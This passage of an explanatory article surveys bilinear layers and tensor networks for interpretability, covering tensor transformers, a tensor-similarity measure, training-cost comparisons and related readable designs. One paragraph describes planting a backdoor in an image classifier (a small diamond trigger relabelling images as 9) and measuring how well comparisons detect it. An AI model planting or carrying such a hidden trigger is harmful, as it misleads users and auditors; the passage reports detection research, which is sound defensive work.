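This is a good result for a three-layer network, but it was possible because the network made little use of its depth. A single layer reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for three. (ReLU networks were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate at every depth from one to four, although the paper's abstract calls the accuracy equal.) Dooms and colleagues warn that deeper models may contain complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

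### Making attention bilinear

Transformers pose another problem, because softmax is not a polynomial. Sharkey's expansion avoided it by holding the attention patterns fixed. Bilinear attention removes softmax and calculates two sets of attention scores, with separate query and key matrices, and multiplies them. The strength with which token s attends to token t is then

a_st = (q_s · k_t)(q′_s · k′_t)

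Each query and key is linear in one token's vector, so the strength has degree 4. Multiplying it by the information the head copies from token t gives degree 5. A transformer with both bilinear attention and bilinear MLP layers is called a tensor transformer. One block has degree 10, so six blocks can have degree one million.

These attention strengths can be negative and need not add up to one. Riggs points out that bilinear attention is less expressive than softmax attention, because the rank of a head's attention pattern cannot exceed the square of the head's dimension. Riggs still found that language models of this kind train nearly as well as standard ones. Those models normalised their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so the algebra does not cover a small part of them.

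### Comparing two networks

The most developed tool for whole tensor networks is "tensor similarity", which measures how alike two networks are. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes this measure, a cosine similarity between the tensors of entire networks. Comparing the networks' outputs on a dataset instead would miss any difference that appears only on other inputs. Comparing their weight matrices directly can make two networks look different even when they implement the same function. For example, exchanging w and v in the earlier AND gate leaves its function unchanged, but the old and new w have a cosine similarity of 0.

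Tensor similarity works with the symmetric form of the tensor, in which such exchanges make no difference. For one output of a bilinear layer without biases, let Q and R be the two networks' symmetric interaction matrices and let tr stand for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The inner product is

⟨Q, R⟩ = 2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R)

and the similarity is ⟨Q, R⟩ / √(⟨Q, Q⟩⟨R, R⟩). This inner product equals the average product of the two outputs over random inputs from a standard Gaussian distribution, so one gets a behavioural comparison over all such inputs without sampling any. The AND gate x1·x2 has a similarity of 1 with its exchanged version and of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with (x1 + x2)²/2.

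For deeper networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a recursion that goes back to the work on χ-nets. Let G_i be a table of inner products between the outputs of layer i in network A and those of layer i in network B. Start with the identity matrix as G_0. Writing G for the previous table, the next one is

G_i = P_A [(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)] P_Bᵀ

The sum of the last table's diagonal is the inner product of the two networks. Each layer needs only a handful of matrix multiplications.

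The recursion accounts for exchanges within a layer but not for every regrouping across layers. Accounting for all of them would require the full tensor, as an appendix explains. For example, if one two-layer network computes (x1·x2)(x3·x4) and another computes (x1·x3)(x2·x4), they implement the same function, but the recursion gives them a similarity of 0. A low score therefore does not show that two deep networks implement different functions, although a score of 1 does show that their functions are the same up to a positive factor.

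Three of the paper's four main experiments used a single bilinear layer, where this problem does not arise. In one, the team trained a network on SVHN digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, and later removed the 9s and brought them back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with and without 9s. For the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, the network after the removal resembled its earlier versions that had never seen a 9. The other measures showed this much more weakly. The same pattern appeared when the team compared the network with the change in weights that came with learning 9 in a separately trained network. This is stronger evidence that the measure captures function, since two separate training runs normally produce quite different weights.

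Another network learned addition modulo 113. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped from chance to perfect long after it had memorised the training examples, an effect called grokking. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising after the jump, and the frequencies it used to represent numbers settled only near the end of training.

In the experiment closest to a safety application, the team planted a backdoor. They put a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. For each measure, they calculated how much more similar networks from the same period, before or after the attack, were than networks from different periods.

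| What the measure compares | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensors of the whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensors for digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The backdoor barely changed outputs on clean images, and only someone who already knows the trigger can obtain outputs on triggered images. The comparison of weight matrices did fairly well, however, and the figure of 0.43 comes from choosing the digit that the attacker had targeted. The method also needs a network from before the attack, so an auditor with only the finished network could not use it.

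The fourth experiment compared 101 training checkpoints of a two-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on The Pile, a large text collection. Tensor similarity revealed several distinct periods of training, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The team did not work out what had changed between the periods. The model had bilinear attention and no MLP layers, so the study's only language model lacked the component Sharkey's note was about.

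Tensor similarity can also mislead because it averages over Gaussian inputs. In a test with nine kinds of input, its correlation with the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them, but only 0.61 for the ninth. In the ninth, one of the four input values was always −10, and many weights had no effect on the answer but still counted towards the similarity. Text is also far from Gaussian, so in a language model the measure could give a lot of weight to differences on inputs that resemble random strings.

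The method does not work for SwiGLU layers. The 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* points out that the three-way array formed by stacking a SwiGLU layer's three weight matrices does not describe what the layer computes.

### Explaining one network

A researcher can learn from a similarity score that two networks differ, and sometimes which output is responsible, but not what either network computes. Tensor similarity could still be valuable for checking explanations, because it can test, without a dataset, whether a simplified network matches the larger one it is meant to explain. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a major purpose of the measure, but their experiments compare stages of training and do not test a proposed explanation. They acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than identifying the components that cause them.

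Finding the explanation has gone less well. Riggs, a senior author of the similarity paper, wrote in 2026 that reverse engineering tensor networks trained on a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks was "STILL REALLY HARD". Riggs could not yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. One difficulty is that ranking directions by their importance to the whole network reduces their number but can leave dense connections between layers. The directions also have to be perpendicular, which makes it harder to find a description with few directions and few connections.

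This comes from a supporter with every reason to report success, so it is strong evidence that exact algebra is not enough. Riggs draws a different lesson: tensor transformers are the easier case, so a researcher who cannot explain one is confused about something fundamental that would also get in the way of understanding ordinary networks. He thinks it is better to work through that confusion in a network that is easy to analyse. The argument is reasonable to the extent that both kinds of network present the same obstacles, and many of the obstacles probably are the same, since bilinear and SwiGLU layers are similar. It is weaker for attention, where Riggs expects larger differences because bilinear attention spreads over more tokens than softmax attention does.

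Riggs and Dooms have since proposed making the problem easier still by training tensor transformers on an artificial language whose rules they choose, so that they would know what a correct explanation has to contain. They would start by combining patterns known from real models, such as induction and fixed word-to-word probabilities, and later add nested brackets and long-range dependencies. So far they have described one early example, a two-layer model without MLP layers. Its weights visibly contain word-to-word probabilities, such as "alice" being followed by "sees" 70% of the time. The language also had four rules linking a word to an earlier one, for example that "big" is followed by "at" if "beach" came before it. Two of these rules were easy to see in the attention weights. The other two appeared as negative entries, which became positive when multiplied by another negative factor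 later in the calculation.

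## Training cost, adoption and the alternatives researchers chose

Nobody can yet explain a whole language model made of bilinear layers, so a developer who adopts them gives up some performance now for benefits that may come later. In the abstract of the 2023 note, Sharkey described the layers as "simultaneously performing better than standard MLPs". They did outperform ReLU and GELU layers in the tests then available, but competitive open models were already moving to SwiGLU, so SwiGLU is the fairer comparison.

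### Loss and speed

The earliest relevant test was discouraging because bilinear layers performed worse than a gated alternative. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) compared layers by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A purely linear network scored 115 and one with bilinear layers scored 61. Their gated linear unit (GLU), which applies a sigmoid function to one branch, scored about 20 points lower than the bilinear network.

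Four years later, Shazeer found the opposite. In transformers of equal size that used the same amount of computation, bilinear layers had a log-perplexity of 1.648, better than the 1.663 of the same sigmoid GLU. One possible reason is that the layers Dauphin and colleagues compared supplied all the nonlinearity before the final softmax, whereas a transformer also has nonlinear attention. If so, bilinear layers may do less well in a network whose attention is also bilinear.

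The table compares bilinear layers with ReLU and SwiGLU in Shazeer's experiment. The last three columns give scores after further training on collections of language-understanding tasks (GLUE and SuperGLUE) and on question answering (SQuAD). Higher scores are better.

| Layer | Log-perplexity | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
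| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |

The bilinear model's perplexity was about 3% lower than the ReLU model's and 1% higher than the SwiGLU model's. These figures come from one full-length run per layer type, but four shorter runs of each gave the same order. The task scores are noisier and mostly inconclusive. Bilinear layers had the best SQuAD score of all eight types tested, but were no better than ReLU on GLUE.

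Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with a six-layer transformer of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They measured loss, the average penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. ReGLU is the version of the bilinear layer with a ReLU on one branch.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs (passes through the data) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
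| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer epochs, but its activation function made each epoch slower, so the two models performed equally when trained for the same time. Pearce and colleagues conclude that bilinear layers have little disadvantage where data is abundant, though they add in a footnote that more efficient code could change this.

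The time saved by leaving out the Swish should become negligible in a large model. Each hidden entry needs one Swish whatever the model's width, but the number of multiplications by weights rises from about 1,500 at a width of 512 to about 24,600 at a width of 8,192. The extra data still has to be processed, so for a large developer, 6% more computing is a better guess than no increase.

In 2026, Riggs ran the largest test so far. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, covering every combination of bilinear or SwiGLU layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and counted how many batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Models with the same type of attention needed almost the same number of batches whether they used bilinear or SwiGLU layers. The full tensor transformer, with bilinear layers and bilinear attention, needed about 4% more batches than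 the standard model, with SwiGLU layers and softmax attention. Nearly all of the increase came from the attention.

Riggs gives several reasons for treating the 4% with caution:

- In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor versions did much worse. He does not take this as a sign that they improve with scale, because he had borrowed code whose settings other people had tuned for standard attention at the smaller size.
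- The second set of query and key matrices in bilinear attention gave those models about 10% more parameters.
- Softmax attention ran much faster, thanks to specialised code for graphics processors. Riggs left this out by assuming equal time per step.
- He did not measure scaling laws, the curves that show how loss falls as models grow.

He personally estimates that this form of attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. It could be better because, without softmax, a model can combine the keys with the values before bringing in the queries. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, but also with the cube of the head's dimension. For a typical head dimension of 128, this reduces computation only beyond about 16,000 tokens.

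The results for the MLP layer alone are fairly consistent, with bilinear layers needing between 0% and 6% more data to match SwiGLU. Sharkey's doubt about larger models remains mostly unanswered, since a model with 500 million parameters is only two or three times the size of Shazeer's and a tiny fraction of the size of current leading models.

### Using the mathematics on ordinary models

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have also looked for ways to apply the same algebra to models that already exist. The most direct is to remove the activation function after training. Swish has a version with an adjustable parameter β:

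Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

SwiGLU uses the Swish function, x · sigmoid(βx), with β = 1. When β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so the function halves its input and the layer becomes bilinear. Researchers can therefore convert a SwiGLU model to a bilinear one by gradually lowering β from 1 to 0 as training continues.

Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with its activation function intact. This is about 5% higher perplexity, a larger increase than in the comparisons from scratch, but the gap was still shrinking. The process took one graphics processor and about 0.01% as much data as the original training. The team tried only one schedule because their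 computing power was limited.

This is a promising way to get a large bilinear model with little compute. However, the team reported only the converted model's loss and did not try to interpret it. The converted model is also a different model from the original, so a developer who converts a model to audit it would have to show that the behaviour in question survived the conversion, which a similar average loss does not guarantee.

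A second approach leaves the model alone and approximates its layers by polynomials. Fitting the best linear approximation requires the covariance between a neuron's output and each of its inputs. Belrose and Rigg obtain this from a standard result for Gaussian inputs. If y is the weighted sum that enters the activation function φ, and x_j is one input with mean zero, then

E[φ(y) x_j] = Cov(y, x_j) · E[φ′(y)]

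so one needs only the average slope of the activation function. They extend the argument to quadratic approximations and to gated layers such as SwiGLU.

For a single ReLU whose input y follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the best quadratic approximation is about 0.20 + 0.50y + 0.20y². It explains 97% of the variance, compared with 73% for the best straight line. A good part of the figure of over 95% on MNIST may therefore come from the shape of ReLU and the assumption of Gaussian inputs, rather than from anything simple that the network learned.

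Memory also limited the method on MNIST. An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and the exact fit for a mixture of Gaussians needs a table with the square of that number of entries, too many for a graphics processor to hold. Belrose and Rigg therefore started from the solution for a simpler distribution and refined it by training on samples. They leave transformers to future work. Errors would be harder to control in a transformer, because a small error in one layer changes the inputs to all later layers.

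A third approach fits a separate bilinear network to a model's activations. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, trained such networks on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small standard language model. A bilinear autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the table of all products x_i x_j, rather than the activation vector x itself as an SAE is, and each of its units is a quadratic function of x. With 1,024 activations, the table has about a million entries, but the reconstruction error can be calculated without building the table. Training took ten minutes on a consumer graphics card.

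The purpose is to find features that are not single directions. Dooms and Gauderis combined related latents and plotted the three most important dimensions of each combination. In one plot, the first digits of years formed a circle. Dooms and Gauderis looked at about 50 candidates and included the plots they found most interesting in the paper. Most of the concepts were mainly linear, with one or a few directions standing out, but roughly half also showed some curved structure.

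In their 2026 follow-up on Qwen 3.5, Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latent: a single squared direction, a sparse combination of several squared directions, and an unrestricted quadratic function. Less restricted latents gave more accurate reconstruction in every layer they tested. But the unrestricted latents mostly used many dimensions, which made them hard to picture, while five dimensions were enough to describe most of the sparse combinations well. One sparse combination placed mentions of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

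The paper also shows how much a description can depend on the autoencoder. The team trained several autoencoders that differed only in how strongly they encouraged sparsity. The spaces they captured were more than 90% similar at comparable settings, but individual latents matched only 15–50%, so the autoencoders capture much the same information but divide it up differently. Dooms and colleagues leave tests that intervene on the latents to later work, so it is not known whether Qwen uses the shapes the autoencoders find.

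Bilinear autoencoders describe patterns in a model's activations, but not how the model's own MLP layers compute those activations, which Sharkey hoped to make visible with his 2023 proposal.

### Adoption

Developers still use gated layers with an activation function. The open models DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all use SwiGLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026), a study of how to recover such layers' weights, also covers a configuration of Google's Gemma with GEGLU, which applies a GELU to one branch. GEGLU and SwiGLU were the two best layers in Shazeer's test. No developer appears to have released a large language model with bilinear layers. The largest known examples, Riggs's 500-million-parameter models and the converted TinyLlama, are experimental.

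The performance results are enough to explain this. A developer that switched from SwiGLU would probably have to spend a few percent more on training to reach the same loss, and would get a model that is easier to analyse but nobody can yet explain. Riggs doubts that developers would use tensor transformers for leading models if they scaled much worse, say by 50%. He has more hope for small models built for one task, such as driving a car, where failure is expensive and a customer might pay for a network that engineers fully understand.

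The research community is also small. Riggs guessed that four or five people were working full time on tensor networks for interpretability. The August 2026 survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* mentions only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse models through this kind of structure. The lack of a breakthrough is therefore weaker evidence against the idea than it would be in a larger field.

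### Sharkey's later research

Sharkey put most of his effort into other approaches. In 2023 he called dictionary learning one of his main bets, and his 2024 research agenda, "Sparsify", continued in that direction. He co-wrote the October 2024 paper on bilinear layers while at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation he co-founded. By June 2025 he had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire and was working on a third approach, parameter decomposition.

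Sharkey explained the change in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025). He and his colleagues had noticed conceptual and practical problems with SAEs. One is that SAE features have a geometry. Features for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen point in similar directions, which should not happen if features are the basic units of the computation. Sharkey thinks this happens because later parts of the network apply the same "German" computation to all three, so he considers it better to study the computations directly.

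Attribution-based parameter decomposition treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for a set of component vectors that meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, as few of them as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output.
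2. Keep only the most influential components and run the network again.
3. Adjust the components so that the second output comes closer to the first.

Like the 2023 proposal, this method looks for simple structure in weights rather than activations. But the proposal was to change the network to suit the mathematics, whereas Sharkey now wanted a method that would work on any network. He told Filan that "ideally you wouldn't have to adapt your interpretability methods" to a gated linear unit or another unfamiliar architecture. The new method also depends on data, unlike the eigendecomposition. Sharkey had come to see this as unavoidable, because what a network does depends on its inputs.

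The new method also had serious drawbacks. Each component needs as much memory as the whole original network, the results were sensitive to the training settings, and as of June 2025 the team had applied it only to small artificial networks. Sharkey preferred it based on his judgement of which problem was more worth solving, which he made before either approach had explained a large model.

Sharkey kept some interest in interpretable architectures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review on which he was the lead author, argues that training a model purely for performance and interpreting it afterwards "may not be optimal". It lists bilinear layers as one of several alternatives, without singling them out as the most promising. The others include sparser activation functions, sparse weights, and networks divided into many specialised "experts", with only a few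 active at a time. The review also suggests fine-tuning existing models to make them more interpretable, which would avoid the cost of training from scratch.

### Other designs meant to be readable

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried two of those alternatives in language models. In 2022, a year before Sharkey's note, Anthropic introduced the softmax linear unit (SoLU), an activation function that strengthens the largest entries of a vector and suppresses the others. This discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. It made more neurons understandable, but the models needed an extra normalisation step to perform as well as ordinary ones, and the researchers suspected that this step let the network spread some features over many neurons again. In 2025, OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron has few connections, so researchers could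 isolate small circuits for simple tasks. These models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, whereas bilinear layers have needed at most a few percent more in tests so far.

Bilinear layers sacrifice little training efficiency because they place few constraints on the network. Their design doesn't ensure that the important pairs are few or that the directions are recognisable. SoLU and sparse weights encourage such structure during training but keep an activation function. Bilinear layers could be combined with sparse weights. If each of a hidden entry's two weight vectors had only ten nonzero weights, the entry would involve at most 100 products of inputs, compared with more than 130,000 in an ordinary bilinear layer of width 512. This would address the main gap in Sharkey's argument, but it would probably bring much of the training inefficiency of sparse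 weights.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons in ordinary networks are already mostly understandable. If he is right, there is less reason to change the layer at all.
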